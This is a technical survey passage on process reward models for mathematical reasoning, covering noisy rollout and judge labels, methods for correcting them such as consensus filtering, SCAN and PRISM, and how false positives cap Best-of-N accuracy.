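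The stronger result is that Best-of-N scores barely distinguish PRMs that find errors well from those that find them poorly. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels scored 69.5% when choosing among answers from a larger generator, Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, and the one trained on PRM800K scored 69.4%. Their F1 scores for finding errors were 28.9 and 56.5, respectively.

The best way to combine a PRM's step scores also suggests what the PRM has learned. Multiplying the scores makes sense if each one is the probability that a step is right. If a score is instead the chance of reaching the right answer from that step, multiplying counts the same uncertainty at every step. Ten steps with a value of 0.5 would give a product of about 0.001, although the solution still has an even chance of ending correctly. Zhang and colleagues found that for PRMs trained on rollout labels, the last step's score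 alone selected answers better than the product or the minimum. For PRMs trained on human or judge labels, the product and the minimum worked better than the last score.

This fits the view that models learn value from rollouts, but the paper's supplementary results support it less clearly. The published Math-Shepherd model averaged 64.1% with the last score, 64.2% with the product and 64.5% with the minimum. Two other published models trained in the Math-Shepherd way also did better with the product than with the last score.

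### From judging steps to judging answers

ProcessBench contains 521 solutions that reach the right answer but contain a wrong step. They are a useful test because a reward model that scores only the answer will accept them. Nine of the eleven PRMs that Zhang and colleagues tested located the error in fewer than half of these cases. The other two were the team's own models, trained on data where rollouts and a judge agreed, and they located it in 54% and 58%.

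The labels account for much of the difference. Averaged over the four sets of problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B located 38.2% of these errors when trained on PRM800K and 3.8% when trained on Math-Shepherd's labels. The GSM8K set has only seven such solutions, but the gap is about as large on the other three. A model could hardly learn this skill from rollout labels, because a wrong step often gets a positive label when the final answer is still correct.

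The other symptom, already seen in the EurusPRM and Math-Shepherd models, is giving the lowest score to the last step, which they did in over 40% of responses. Errors usually begin much earlier. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) describes flawed PRM800K solutions that average 13.3 steps, with the first error around step 6. In the olympiad proofs that Pandit and colleagues had experts grade, errors also tended to appear in the middle. Giving a wrong final answer a low score is not a mistake, but the step that caused the wrong answer should score at least as low.

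Zhang and colleagues' explanation, tuning for Best-of-N, is plausible, because a developer who keeps the version that selects the most right answers may well keep the one that relies most on the final answer. Rollout labels could have the same effect without any tuning. Labels for early steps depend on what the completer does next, but the last step's label is practically the outcome label, so it is the most predictable one for the PRM to learn. Either cause could produce a PRM that scores solutions mainly by their final answers and is therefore an ORM in practice.

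### How automatic labels could beat PRM800K

Two earlier papers reported that automatic labels beat human ones. *Math-Shepherd* reported this for Best-of-N on MATH, and Luo and colleagues, who developed OmegaPRM, reported it for a majority vote over 64 answers, weighted by a PRM.

| Generator and test set | Plain majority vote | Math-Shepherd labels | PRM800K labels | OmegaPRM labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
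| Gemini Pro, MATH500 | 67.2 | 67.2 | 67.6 | 69.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B, MATH500 | 54.7 | 57.4 | 57.2 | 58.2 |
| Gemini Pro, GSM8K | 92.7 | 92.7 | 92.9 | 93.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B, GSM8K | 90.6 | 90.5 | 91.7 | 92.2 |

OmegaPRM's labels outperformed PRM800K's by 0.5 to 1.8 points in all four comparisons. Math-Shepherd's labels outperformed PRM800K's in only one, by 0.2 points, so Math-Shepherd's advantage did not carry over to these generators.

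These two papers' results are compatible with Zhang and colleagues' because they concern a different skill. Both papers compared label sources by the answers that the PRMs helped to select, and a PRM can be good at selecting answers while missing most wrong steps. Luo and colleagues also measured the accuracy of step judgements, but only to compare ways of training on their own labels. Neither paper shows how much the noise in its labels affected the PRM.

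Training on data that matched the generator probably helped too, and is part of *Math-Shepherd*'s own explanation. *PRM-BAS* (2025) supports this with models that reason about images. It trained one PRM on data from Qwen2-VL-7B and another on data from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, then used each to guide Qwen2-VL-7B. The PRM trained on Qwen2-VL-7B's own data did significantly better. So a developer who automatically labels a generator's own solutions may get a better selector than one who buys more accurate labels for another model's solutions. Label accuracy seems to matter more for finding errors, since PRM800K gave the best error-finder in the Qwen comparison even though GPT-4 wrote its solutions.

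### Too few wrong steps

Even perfectly accurate labels can make a PRM lenient if few of them are negative. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, point out that 73.1% of the steps in PRM800K are correct, but only 14.2% of the solutions are. One wrong step makes a whole solution wrong, so a dataset of mostly wrong solutions can still contain mostly correct steps. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 4, showed the same contrast in Pandit and colleagues' test, where it got more than half of its steps right but produced only 4 fully correct solutions out of 72.

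Lightman and colleagues widened the gap in PRM800K by favouring convincing wrong answers. In the small first phase, 85.1% of solutions ended correctly, compared with 13.2% in the main phase. Because labellers stopped at the first error, each solution in the main phase supplied several positive labels and at most one negative label. If the first error is at step 6, five of the six labels are positive.

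The proportion of right steps in the training data affects the scores a PRM learns. Suppose a step's wording is twice as common among wrong steps as among right ones. In a balanced dataset, the odds that the step is right are 1 to 2, so the PRM learns a score of 0.33. If right steps outnumber wrong ones by 73 to 27, the odds become 73 to 54, and the score rises to 0.57. The step then passes a threshold of 0.5, even though its wording is evidence that it is wrong.

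The imbalance doesn't change the order of the steps, because it multiplies the predicted odds that each step is correct by the same factor. A developer could undo much of the effect by raising the threshold. If correct steps are as common where the PRM will be used as in its training data, the higher score is the best estimate. But it is a poor guide for someone who would rather check ten correct steps than miss one error.

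Agrawal and colleagues argue that cross-entropy training on unbalanced, noisy labels makes PRMs reward plausible but wrong steps. They list how well several models recognise right and wrong steps on PRMBench.

| Model | Right steps recognised | Wrong steps recognised |
|---|---|---|
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 21.2% |
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 95.4% | 30.7% |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.3% | 50.9% |
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 58.2% |
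| GenPRM-7B | 52.3% | 73.9% |

Qwen-PRM-7B, a leading model of its size, misses more than two-thirds of the wrong steps, but the table doesn't isolate the cause. GPT-4o, a general model prompted to act as a judge, is also lenient, while GenPRM-7B is too strict. Qwen-PRM-7B appears to be the model that Zhang and colleagues released, which was trained on rollout and judge labels, so PRM800K's proportions can't directly explain its leniency. Rollout data can be even more lopsided than PRM800K. In the image-reasoning dataset, fewer than 4% of the steps had a label of 0.

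The imbalance in PRM800K also came with a benefit. In a smaller experiment, Lightman and colleagues estimated that labelling convincing wrong answers was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as labelling solutions chosen at random. A PRM apparently learns more from a convincing error than from an obvious one, even when the dataset has relatively few negative labels. Agrawal and colleagues' remedy, which trains on pairs of right and wrong steps, also relies on hard examples.

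### When the generator, labeller and reward model are related

Zhang and colleagues used Qwen models to write the solutions, complete them and judge them, and as the starting point for the PRMs. If related models tend to make the same mistakes, the labeller may miss the generator's errors, and the PRM may readily learn to miss them too.

An error shared by the generator and the labeling model affects the two kinds of automatic label differently. Suppose a generator treats cos(180° − θ) as equal to cos θ. A judge that makes the same error marks the step correct, and there is no outside check on that label. A completer that makes the same error continues from the false identity to a wrong answer, which doesn't match the answer key, so the step correctly gets a negative label. A shared error can therefore make a rollout label more accurate. Rollout labels are weak when the completer doesn't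 share the error and repairs the step, because the bad step can then get a positive label.

There is little direct evidence about step judgements. *Sci-Rho* (2026), a benchmark of science problems, had GPT-5.4 judge the steps of its own solutions, then repeated the evaluation with Gemini 2.5 Pro. It measures how fragile a model's reasoning is by the gap between two step scores, which across subjects was 13.0 to 20.8 points with GPT-5.4 as the judge and 15.5 to 25.0 points with Gemini. Gemini found somewhat more fragility, but the conclusion stayed the same. Both judges had a reference solution to compare with, so a shared misconception was less likely than it usually is when a model labels steps for a PRM. *Sci-Rho* also didn't train a PRM on either set of judgements.

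The *PRM-BAS* result is direct evidence about PRM training, and there a closer relation between the PRM and its generator helped. The result shows that familiar training data is useful, but not whether the PRM missed errors it shared with its generator.

The clearest evidence of a shared blind spot comes from whole answers to questions about medical images. *Verification Mirage* (2026) gave each model wrong answers from six generators, including itself, without revealing who had written them. After adjusting for how often each model accepts answers and how convincing each generator's errors are, it found that models had consistently higher odds of accepting a wrong answer if they had produced it. This is only an analogy for step labels, but a close one, because both tasks involve recognising an error rather than choosing the nicer text.

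Preference leakage is a more distant analogy. In *Preference Leakage* (2025), Li, Sun and colleagues trained small "student" models on responses written by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3, then had the same three models judge the students in pairs. The leakage score measures how far a student's win rate under its related judge exceeds its average win rate under the two judges, as a percentage of that average. If a student wins 60% of comparisons under its related judge and 40% under the other, the average is 50% and the excess is 10 points, or 20% of the average. The table gives the scores for the pair of GPT-4o and Gemini students under different relationships between the judge and the model that wrote the training data.

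| Relation between the data's author and the judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Author trained on the judge's outputs, same instructions | 19.3% |
| Author trained on the judge's outputs, different instructions | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The bias weakened as the models became less closely related, but it didn't always appear even when they were identical, and it was close to zero for the pair of GPT-4o and Llama students. Much of it concerned style. Rewriting the responses in a neutral style cut the score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, although the judges could not reliably recognise their own students' responses. Mathematical questions showed the least leakage, so the result gives only modest reason to worry about labels for right and wrong steps. It is more relevant to the preference scores that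 splitting methods divide among tokens.

Other studies of self-preference are also evidence against a simple rule. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) found that 8 of 20 judges favoured their own outputs, 9 disfavoured them and 3 were close to neutral. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) tested whether four models resisted verified corrections to their own drafts, and found little or no self-preference. Both studies are only analogies, though the second involves a task with a checkable answer.

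An obvious precaution is to take the judge from another family. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why this may achieve less than one would hope. If two models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the chance that both accept a false claim is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ · √( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) · *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) )

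Suppose both models accept 30% of false claims. If the correlation between their errors is ρ = 0.36, they share an error on 16.6% of those claims, and at ρ = 0.26 they share one on 14.5%. If the correlation stays at 0.36 but the second model's error rate falls to 20%, the share drops to 12.6%. In this example, making the second model more accurate reduces shared errors more than making its errors less correlated with the first model's.

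Those two correlations are the averages that Gorbett and colleagues measured within and across model families. They compared 15 open models on fixed true-or-false claims, using simple classifiers applied to each model's internal activations. Pairs from the same family shared an error on 9.8% of false claims, and pairs from different families on 8.9%. With another type of classifier the figures were 8.4% and 8.9%, so same-family pairs no longer shared more errors. This comparison is also an analogy, since neither model had written the claims. Errors may be more strongly correlated when one model judges another's reasoning.

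Adding more judges has a similar limit. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models, used as judges, together provided only about as much information as two independent judges would. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that both people and models had the most trouble noticing omitted steps, which leave no false statement to identify. Rollouts may not catch these omissions either, because a completer can often reach the right answer without the missing step.

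A direct test of shared blind spots would train two PRMs from the same base model on the same solutions, one with step labels from a related judge and one with labels from an unrelated judge, and compare which human-marked errors each PRM misses. The two judges would need to be equally accurate, because otherwise a better judge could look like a more independent one.

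## Correcting the labels and training despite their errors

Systematic errors persist even with more rollouts and more data, so a remedy has to either add information that rollouts lack, such as a judge's reading of the step or a worked solution, or change what the PRM learns from the labels it has.

### Keeping what two labellers agree on

Zhang and colleagues label every solution in two ways. They derive hard labels from eight rollouts per step, and they use Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to judge each step. They keep a solution for training only if both methods place the first error at the same step or both find no error. They call this consensus filtering.

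A calculation with invented rates shows why agreement helps. As in an earlier example, suppose a quarter of all steps are wrong, and the completer reaches the correct answer 5% of the time from a wrong step and 30% of the time from a valid one. Suppose also that the judge misses 40% of wrong steps, rejects 5% of valid ones, and errs independently of the rollouts.

| Labels | Steps that keep a label | Labels that are false |
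|---|---|---|
| Eight rollouts | 100% | 13% |
| Judge | 100% | 14% |
| Both, where they agree | 81% | 4% |

Filtering removes a larger share of solutions than of steps, because the two methods must agree on every step of a solution up to the first error. If they agree on each step 81% of the time, they agree on all of four steps 42% of the time. Zhang and colleagues kept about 40% of their 860,000 solutions, and half of the 3 million in a later run.

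Filtering also changes the mix of data. In the example, wrong steps make up 25% of all steps but only about 17% of those that remain, because the two methods disagree more often about wrong steps. Filtering is also more likely to remove long solutions and hard problems, although those examples are probably the most useful for training a PRM.

The PRM trained on the filtered 40% found errors much better than one trained on all the rollout labels. But it was only about as good as the PRM trained on the judge's labels for all 860,000 solutions, so the judge alone would have done about as well. The filter reduced the compute needed for training but not for labelling, because the rollouts and the judge both had to process every solution first.

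In the larger run, a 7-billion-parameter PRM trained on the 1.5 million surviving solutions reached a ProcessBench F1 of 73.5, and a 72-billion-parameter one reached 78.3. The judge that helped label the data scores 61.2, so even the smaller PRM outperformed it at a tenth of its size. Filtering can't be the whole reason, because training on the small filtered set only matched training on the judge's labels. The larger set had about four times as many solutions, and some of them apparently came from newer generators.

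Agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence that a label is correct if they make the same mistakes. A false identity that all the models treat as true rarely passes the filter, because the rollouts that use it reach wrong answers. The filter is less effective against a slip that the completer corrects and the judge misses. If the two methods' errors on wrong steps have a correlation of 0.36, the share of false labels in the example rises from 4% to about 7%.

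### Where to draw the line between right and wrong

On unfiltered data, Zhang and colleagues found little difference between hard and soft labels. PRMs trained on each kind had the same average F1 of 40.2. After filtering, hard labels were clearly better, both for finding errors and for choosing answers.

This makes sense because, on unfiltered data, a low soft label can be a sign of an error that the hard label misses. But once a judge has confirmed that a step is right, a soft label of 0.3 mostly means that the rest of the problem is hard for the completer. Training on it teaches the PRM to give low scores to valid steps on hard problems. Luo and colleagues preferred soft labels on data without such a filter, so the two results are compatible.

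Zhang and colleagues also varied how many of a step's eight rollouts had to succeed for it to get a positive label. They tried thresholds from 1/8 to 7/8 on the 3 million unfiltered solutions. Both kinds of test result got worse as the threshold rose, so the best rule was to label a step wrong only if all eight rollouts failed.

The binomial formula suggests why. With the rates from the example above, requiring two successes instead of one has these effects:

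| Successes required out of eight | Wrong steps marked right | Valid steps marked wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 6% | 87% |
| 2 | 6% | 26% | 79% |

The stricter rule catches most of the wrong steps but rejects a quarter of the valid ones, and there are three times as many valid steps as wrong ones. The best threshold also depends on the number of rollouts. With 64 rollouts, requiring eight successes would separate these valid and wrong steps almost perfectly. However, no threshold suits both easy and hard problems.

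### Comparing steps with a worked solution

Many problem sets include worked solutions, but rollout methods use only the final answer. *SPARE* (Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych, 2025) has a language model use the whole worked solution. In a single pass, the model matches each step of the candidate solution to the relevant reference steps, explains whether they agree, and labels the step. For the pencil problem, it would match "3 × 12 = 38" to "3 × 12 = 36" in the reference and report a numerical error.

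The candidate and reference solutions need not have the same steps. One candidate step may combine three reference steps, or the reverse. About 20% of the steps that the researchers labelled by hand required comparing one step with several. They used Llama-3-8B for both SPARE and rollouts, and checked the labels on 30 GSM8K solutions and 56 MATH solutions.

| | Rollouts | SPARE |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people, GSM8K | 87.3% | 87.5% |
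| Agreement with people, MATH | 76.4% | 76.2% |
| Tokens per MATH solution | 10,569 | 4,591 |
| Seconds per MATH solution | 40.5 | 15.5 |

SPARE is as accurate as rollouts and uses less than half the compute, but it makes different mistakes. More than 80% of the steps it rejects are wrong, but it also accepts many wrong steps. Rollouts catch more than 80% of the wrong steps but also reject many valid ones, as expected from a completer that often fails to solve competition problems. Rizvi and colleagues suggest combining the two methods.

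The PRMs trained on SPARE's labels are lenient too. The best of them, with 3 billion parameters, accepted 85% of the sound OlympiadBench solutions in ProcessBench but located only 11% of the errors, for an F1 of 19.6. Its small training set of 40,500 samples may partly explain this leniency.

SPARE also works outside mathematics. On a set of spatial reasoning questions, choosing among 20 answers with its PRM gave an accuracy of 43.7%, compared with 41.7% with an ORM. But the method needs good reference solutions, and Rizvi and colleagues did not test it with faulty ones.

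### Discounting rollouts that repair the step

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* tackles false positives at their source. A judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, reads each successful rollout and decides whether a later step explicitly corrects the step under examination. If it does, the rollout counts as a failure for that step. Let *R*_j be 1 if rollout *j* makes such a correction and 0 otherwise. The new label is

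hard label = 1 if *a*_j = *a*\* and *R*_j = 0 for at least one *j*, and 0 otherwise

In the pencil problem, both successful rollouts after the step 3 × 12 = 38 redo the multiplication, so they no longer count, and the step's label changes from 1 to 0.

The judge's task is easier than checking the mathematics directly, because it only has to check whether a later step contradicts an earlier one. But it must read every successful rollout in the paper's dataset, which has about a million steps with eight rollouts each.

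The correction improved agreement with the human labels of PRM800K for all seven completers. With a 14-billion-parameter judge, the gains ranged from 1 to 10 percentage points, but the corrected labels still agreed with people on only 67 to 71% of steps. A wrong step keeps its positive label if its error doesn't affect the answer, like "there are 2 days in a day", because the completer doesn't need to correct it. It also keeps that label if the completer silently replaces the error and the judge doesn't notice. The rule can't fix false negatives directly, because it only turns successes into failures.

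### Letting the PRM overrule its labels

For the remaining errors, the same paper uses the PRM itself. After training on the corrected labels, the PRM scores every step in the training data again. If its score *r* is far from the current label *y*, the score replaces the label:

new label = *r* if |*r* − *y*| > δ, and *y* otherwise

The PRM then trains on the new labels. The researchers repeated this three times, lowering δ from 0.3 to 0.2 and then 0.1. A step with a label of 0 and a score of 0.7 gets a new label of 0.7 in the first round. A step with a label of 1 and a score of 0.85 keeps its label until the third round.

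The table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter PRM. The last column is the average accuracy over four benchmarks when the PRM chose among eight answers from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

| Training labels | ProcessBench F1 | OlympiadBench errors located | Sound OlympiadBench solutions accepted | Best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rollouts | 30.4 | 12.6% | 60.1% | 71.5 |
| Repairing rollouts discounted | 44.3 | 22.5% | 61.2% | 74.7 |
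| The same, then relabelled by the PRM | 57.4 | 35.8% | 60.5% | 75.9 |

The paper's listed accuracies imply an F1 of about 47 in the second row, so discounting may account for slightly more of the improvement. Both stages found more errors without rejecting more sound solutions. The improvement was less useful for choosing answers, since a majority vote already scored 75.8%.

One solution in the paper lists 3, 7 and 481 as the prime factors of 10101, although 481 is 13 × 37. The PRM trained on ordinary rollouts gave this factorization a score of 0.89. The score was 0.43 after discounting and 0.36 after relabelling.

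A PRM can correct the labels it learned from because it starts as a language model that can already do a good deal of mathematics, and because training averages out errors that fit no pattern. When its prediction contradicts an isolated label, the label may well be wrong.

The same rule can reinforce errors that do fit a pattern. In the previous section's example of steps that use a textbook method, the PRM learned a score of 0.95 although only 20% of the steps were right. A wrong step labeled 1 keeps its label because the label is close to this score. The few steps labeled 0 are all wrong, so their labels are correct, but the rule changes them to 0.95.

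The paper argues that little noise remains after discounting, so when a label and a score strongly disagree, the label is more likely to be wrong. Its own comparison with human labels makes this doubtful. Relabelling helped on balance, as the large rise in F1 shows, but it could still have made some kinds of error harder to detect.

### Allowing for the completer's skill

Ding and colleagues correct the labels without a judge. Their method, SCAN, uses the completer's self-confidence SC(*q*), which is its success rate on the question from the start. If *c* is a step's soft label, steps within two places of the first predicted error get

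label = min( *c* / SC(*q*), 1 )

and all earlier steps get a label of 1. The predicted error itself has *c* = 0 and so a label of 0, and the method ignores everything after it.

Dividing the success rate after a step by the completer's initial success rate on the problem makes labels from weak and strong completers more comparable. If a completer solves a problem 40% of the time and still succeeds 40% of the time after a step, the step did no harm, so its label is 1 instead of 0.4. The softer labels near the predicted error allow for rollouts' tendency to place errors slightly too late. A tolerance of two steps worked better than larger or smaller ones.

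SCAN also selects problems that the completer usually solves, because labels on them are more reliable. It treats solutions with right answers as fully correct and runs rollouts only on solutions with wrong answers. This let it produce 197,000 labelled solutions in about 375 GPU-hours, with completers of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

The paper's headline result is a rise in ProcessBench F1 from 19.9 to 59.1. The starting figure is the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct when prompted to judge steps, before any training as a PRM, so most of the rise could come from ordinary PRM training. A fairer comparison used 100,000 samples with and without SCAN, with QwQ-32B as a second labeller in both cases. F1 was 52.5 without SCAN and 60.8 with it.

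The score of 59.1 is slightly above the 56.5 of the PRM trained on PRM800K's human labels, but the two PRMs differ on hard problems. On OlympiadBench, SCAN's PRM located 44% of the errors and accepted 48% of the sound solutions, while the PRM trained on human labels located 36% and accepted 87%. SCAN's training data contain few problems that were hard for its completers, which may be why its PRM rejects so many sound olympiad solutions.

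In a sample of 60 errors, SCAN's PRM found 15 of 20 miscalculations but only 9 of 20 logical errors and 10 of 20 misunderstood concepts.

We can compare the rules so far on two steps with false labels. The first is the incorrect step 3 × 12 = 38 in the pencil problem, which has a soft label of 0.5. The second is the valid reduction modulo 7 in the olympiad problem, in a case where all eight rollouts fail. Suppose the completer solves the pencil problem 90% of the time and the olympiad problem 4% of the time, and a PRM scores the first step 0.2 and the second 0.7.

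| Rule | 3 × 12 = 38 (wrong) | Reduction modulo 7 (valid) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hard label | 1 | 0 |
| Consensus with an accurate judge | solution discarded | solution discarded |
| Comparison with a worked solution | 0 | 1, if the reference uses the same idea |
| Discounting repairs | 0 | 0 |
| Discounting, then relabelling with δ = 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 |
| SCAN | 0.56 | problem not used |

Consensus filtering removes both false labels but learns nothing from either step. SCAN softens the false positive and avoids the hard problem altogether.

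### Learning from pairs of steps

Agrawal and colleagues change the training objective instead. Their method, PRISM, presents a right step and a wrong step that continue the same partial solution, and trains the PRM to score the right one higher:

loss = −log σ( *r*(right step) − *r*(wrong step) )

The paired loss has the same form as the DPO loss. After "The total is 3 × 12", for example, the right step might be "3 × 12 = 36" and the wrong one "3 × 12 = 38". If the PRM scores them 0.85 and 0.80, cross-entropy penalizes the 0.80 heavily and pushes it towards 0. The paired loss depends only on the 0.05 difference between the scores and widens it. Pairing each right step with one wrong step also removes the surplus of right steps in the data.

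PRM800K supplied about 26,000 such pairs. To get more, PRISM takes a later step from the same solution and uses it as the wrong continuation. In a sound solution to the pencil problem, "26 / 2 = 13" would be wrong right after "The total is 3 × 12", because the solution hasn't yet derived the 26. This raised the number of pairs to about 220,000 without new human labels. But it teaches the PRM that a true statement is wrong if it comes too early, so the PRM might penalise a strong generator for skipping routine steps.

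Agrawal and colleagues then removed the pairs that the existing PRM ranked in the wrong order, because they found such pairs too hard to learn from reliably. They trained on the remaining 132,000 pairs, from easy to hard. Some of the discarded pairs may have had bad labels, but others must have contained the convincing errors that the PRM was missing.

They started from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the PRM that Zhang and colleagues trained on filtered labels, and tested each version on PRMBench.

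| Training | Wrong steps accepted | Right steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Original PRM | 69.3% | 4.3% |
| Cross-entropy on the enlarged data | 67.0% | 6.0% |
| Paired loss, 12,000 human-labelled pairs | 61.1% | 7.1% |
| Full PRISM | 47.1% | 12.7% |

The second row shows that the extra data alone did little. A stricter threshold would also have made the original PRM accept fewer wrong steps, but PRISM balanced the two kinds of error better at a range of thresholds.

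On ProcessBench, PRISM did not improve the PRM's balance between locating errors and accepting sound solutions, and the average F1 stayed at about 72 to 73. On OlympiadBench, the share of errors located rose from 54.6% to 58.5%, while the share of sound solutions accepted fell from 85.5% to 72.6%. PRISM seems to have made the PRM more likely to flag errors, which is useful if a missed error does more harm than a false alarm.

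The paired loss could also help with rollout labels. Both steps in a pair belong to the same problem and follow the same text, so a bias due to the problem's difficulty would affect both. The loss would not help if the completer is better at continuing from the wrong step than from the right one. Agrawal and colleagues trained only on human labels and steps derived from them, so their results don't show whether the loss helps with rollout labels.

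### Creating wrong steps on purpose

If trainers change a correct step into a wrong one, they know where the error is. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) trains one language model to make such changes and another, the PRM, to detect them. The first model receives a reward of +1 for a wrong step that the PRM accepts, 0 for a wrong step that the PRM detects, and −1 if the altered step is still correct. The PRM receives +1 for classifying a step correctly and −1 otherwise. Half of the steps the PRM trains on are unaltered, and the rest come from current and earlier versions of the first model.

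A program decides whether an altered step is really wrong. It checks that the step still resembles the original, then compares the formulas, numbers and units in the two steps. The label comes from this comparison with a reference step rather than from the outcome, so no rollouts are needed.

The errors became subtler as training went on. In one problem, a die has the faces 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8, which change after the first roll depending on whether the result is odd or even. After 500 training steps, the model miscounted the odd faces. After 3,000, it correctly found the chance of rolling a 2 next in each case, 2/6 and 1/6, but took their plain average, 1/4. It should have weighted them by the chances of an odd and an even first roll, 1/3 and 2/3, which gives 2/9.

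Juneja and colleagues used the PRM to guide four larger models on five mathematics benchmarks. They report an average gain of 3.4 points over the best previous trained PRM, although a plain average of the scores in their table gives 2.3. Training took 72 GPU-hours, compared with 60 for that earlier method.

The PRM still missed some reasoning errors. For example, it accepted a solution that applied the alternating series test to a series whose signs do not alternate from term to term. Juneja and colleagues suspect that their error-writing model rarely produces mistakes about the conditions of a theorem. A PRM trained this way learns to detect errors that the error-writing model can produce and the program can confirm, which may differ from those a generator makes on its own.

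### Labels without an answer key

*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) uses no outcome labels. Qwen3-32B checks each of 64,000 solutions 16 times without seeing the correct answer, which takes about a million checks. A majority vote among the 16 checks decides the label of each step. The researchers then pick one check that matches the vote at every step and train a 14-billion-parameter PRM to reproduce that check's verdicts.

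| Source of the step labels | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|
| One check | 63.9 |
| One check, with the reference answer | 66.4 |
| Vote over 16 checks, without the answer | 67.5 |

Repeated checking helped 1.1 points more than giving the judge the reference answer. Rahman and colleagues explain that the reference answer draws the judge's attention to the outcome, so the judge tends to approve flawed steps in solutions that end correctly and reject sound steps in solutions that don't. The difference is small, but the error they describe can also occur in rollout labels.

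Voting removes only errors that vary from one check to the next. On 788 steps that the researchers labelled themselves, a single check matched their labels 76% of the time and the vote matched them 89% of the time. If the 16 checks had made independent errors at the same rate on every step, the vote would have been right about 99% of the time. The judge therefore probably makes most of the remaining errors repeatedly on the same steps, and more checks would not remove them. With a 14-billion-parameter judge, the vote gave an F1 of 65.1, so a better judge still helps.

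### Trained PRMs and general models as judges

The table compares ProcessBench scores from these papers. The general models judged the steps when prompted, without special training for the task.

| Model | Type | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | general reasoning model | 87.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | PRM, consensus filtering | 78.3 |
| UniversalPRM-7B | PRM, rollouts and judges | 74.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | PRM, consensus filtering | 73.5 |
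| QwQ-32B-Preview | general reasoning model | 71.5 |
| ScalePRM, 14B | PRM, repeated checks | 67.5 |
| GPT-4o | general model | 61.9 |
| SCAN, 7B | PRM, corrected rollouts | 59.1 |

By January 2025, o1-mini, a general reasoning model, was already almost ten points ahead of the best PRM that Zhang and colleagues tested. Its lead was larger on harder problems, such as those in OlympiadBench, where it reached an F1 of 87.2 and the 72-billion-parameter PRM reached 74.3. Reasoning models have improved a lot since then, so a current one would probably do better still. Small PRMs seem to have improved more slowly, since Agrawal and colleagues still used the 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM as their state-of-the-art baseline in June 2026.

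Trained PRMs are still faster than reasoning models. Ding and colleagues found that their PRM scored 44 solutions per second on four GPUs. On the same GPUs, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model of similar size, judged 0.5 solutions per second and had a lower F1, 53.4. A developer who has to score millions of solutions during training may still prefer the PRM, and can use a strong reasoning model to label the PRM's training data.

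## What happens when search and training rely on the faulty scores

Best-of-N and reinforcement learning both favour the solutions that a PRM scores highest. These include wrong solutions that the PRM overrates, so both methods tend to select for the PRM's errors instead of averaging them out.

### A ceiling for Best-of-N

Agrawal and colleagues calculate how much accuracy Best-of-N can lose this way. Their reward model only approves or rejects whole solutions, and Best-of-N picks one of the approved solutions at random. Let *p* be the share of the generator's solutions that are right, *a* the share of wrong solutions that the reward model approves, and *b* the share of right solutions that it rejects. With many candidates, it almost certainly approves at least one, so the accuracy tends to the share of approved solutions that are right:

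*p*(1 − *b*) / ( *p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a* )

If the reward model never rejects a right solution, this becomes *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*a*). The table shows results for a generator that is right 30% of the time.

| Wrong solutions approved, *a* | Right solutions rejected, *b* | Accuracy with 8 candidates | Limit with many candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 68% | 68% |
| 5% | 0 | 86% | 90% |
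| 0 | 50% | 78% | 100% |
| 20% | 50% | 50% | 52% |

False positives set a ceiling that adding candidates cannot raise. In the first row, eight candidates already reach it. False negatives alone only slow the approach to 100%, and 32 candidates would bring the third row above 99%. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that trainers should focus on false positives.

The last row shows a limit to this advice. False negatives are harmless in the long run only if there are no false positives. Otherwise they also lower the ceiling, here from 68% to 52%, because a smaller share of the approved solutions is right. The ceiling depends on the ratio *a* / (1 − *b*), so a stricter reward model helps only if it cuts the approval of wrong solutions by a larger factor than the approval of right ones. PRISM, a paired training method, did this for single steps on PRMBench.

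The theorem also assumes that the candidates are independent and that *p* and *a* are the same throughout. In practice, errors cluster. Suppose a PRM approves every wrong solution to one-fifth of the problems and no wrong solution to the others. The average *a* is still 20%, but Best-of-N approaches 100% accuracy on four-fifths of the problems and stays at 30% on the other fifth, or 86% overall. This is better than 68%, but extra candidates don't help on the problems where the PRM approves every wrong solution.

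Differences in difficulty have the opposite effect. If the generator is right 55% of the time on half the problems and 5% of the time on the other half, with *a* = 20% everywhere, the ceilings are 86% and 21%, which average 53%. So Best-of-N is weakest on hard problems, where people most need help choosing an answer.

### When more candidates do harm

In this model, extra candidates never reduce accuracy as long as the reward model does better than chance. Real PRMs give graded scores, so extra candidates can reduce accuracy. Suppose one solution in a hundred contains an error yet gets a PRM score of 0.99, while sound solutions never score above 0.95. At least one such solution appears in 4% of sets of four candidates and 92% of sets of 256, and one is selected whenever any appear.

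*Math-Shepherd* reported an early sign of this in 2023. As the number of candidates rose, selection improved with 70-billion-parameter reward models but got worse with 7-billion-parameter models. Small reward models also did worse than a majority vote when they chose among a larger generator's answers. The paper recommended using a reward model at least as strong as the generator, which is hard to do when the generator is the developer's strongest model.

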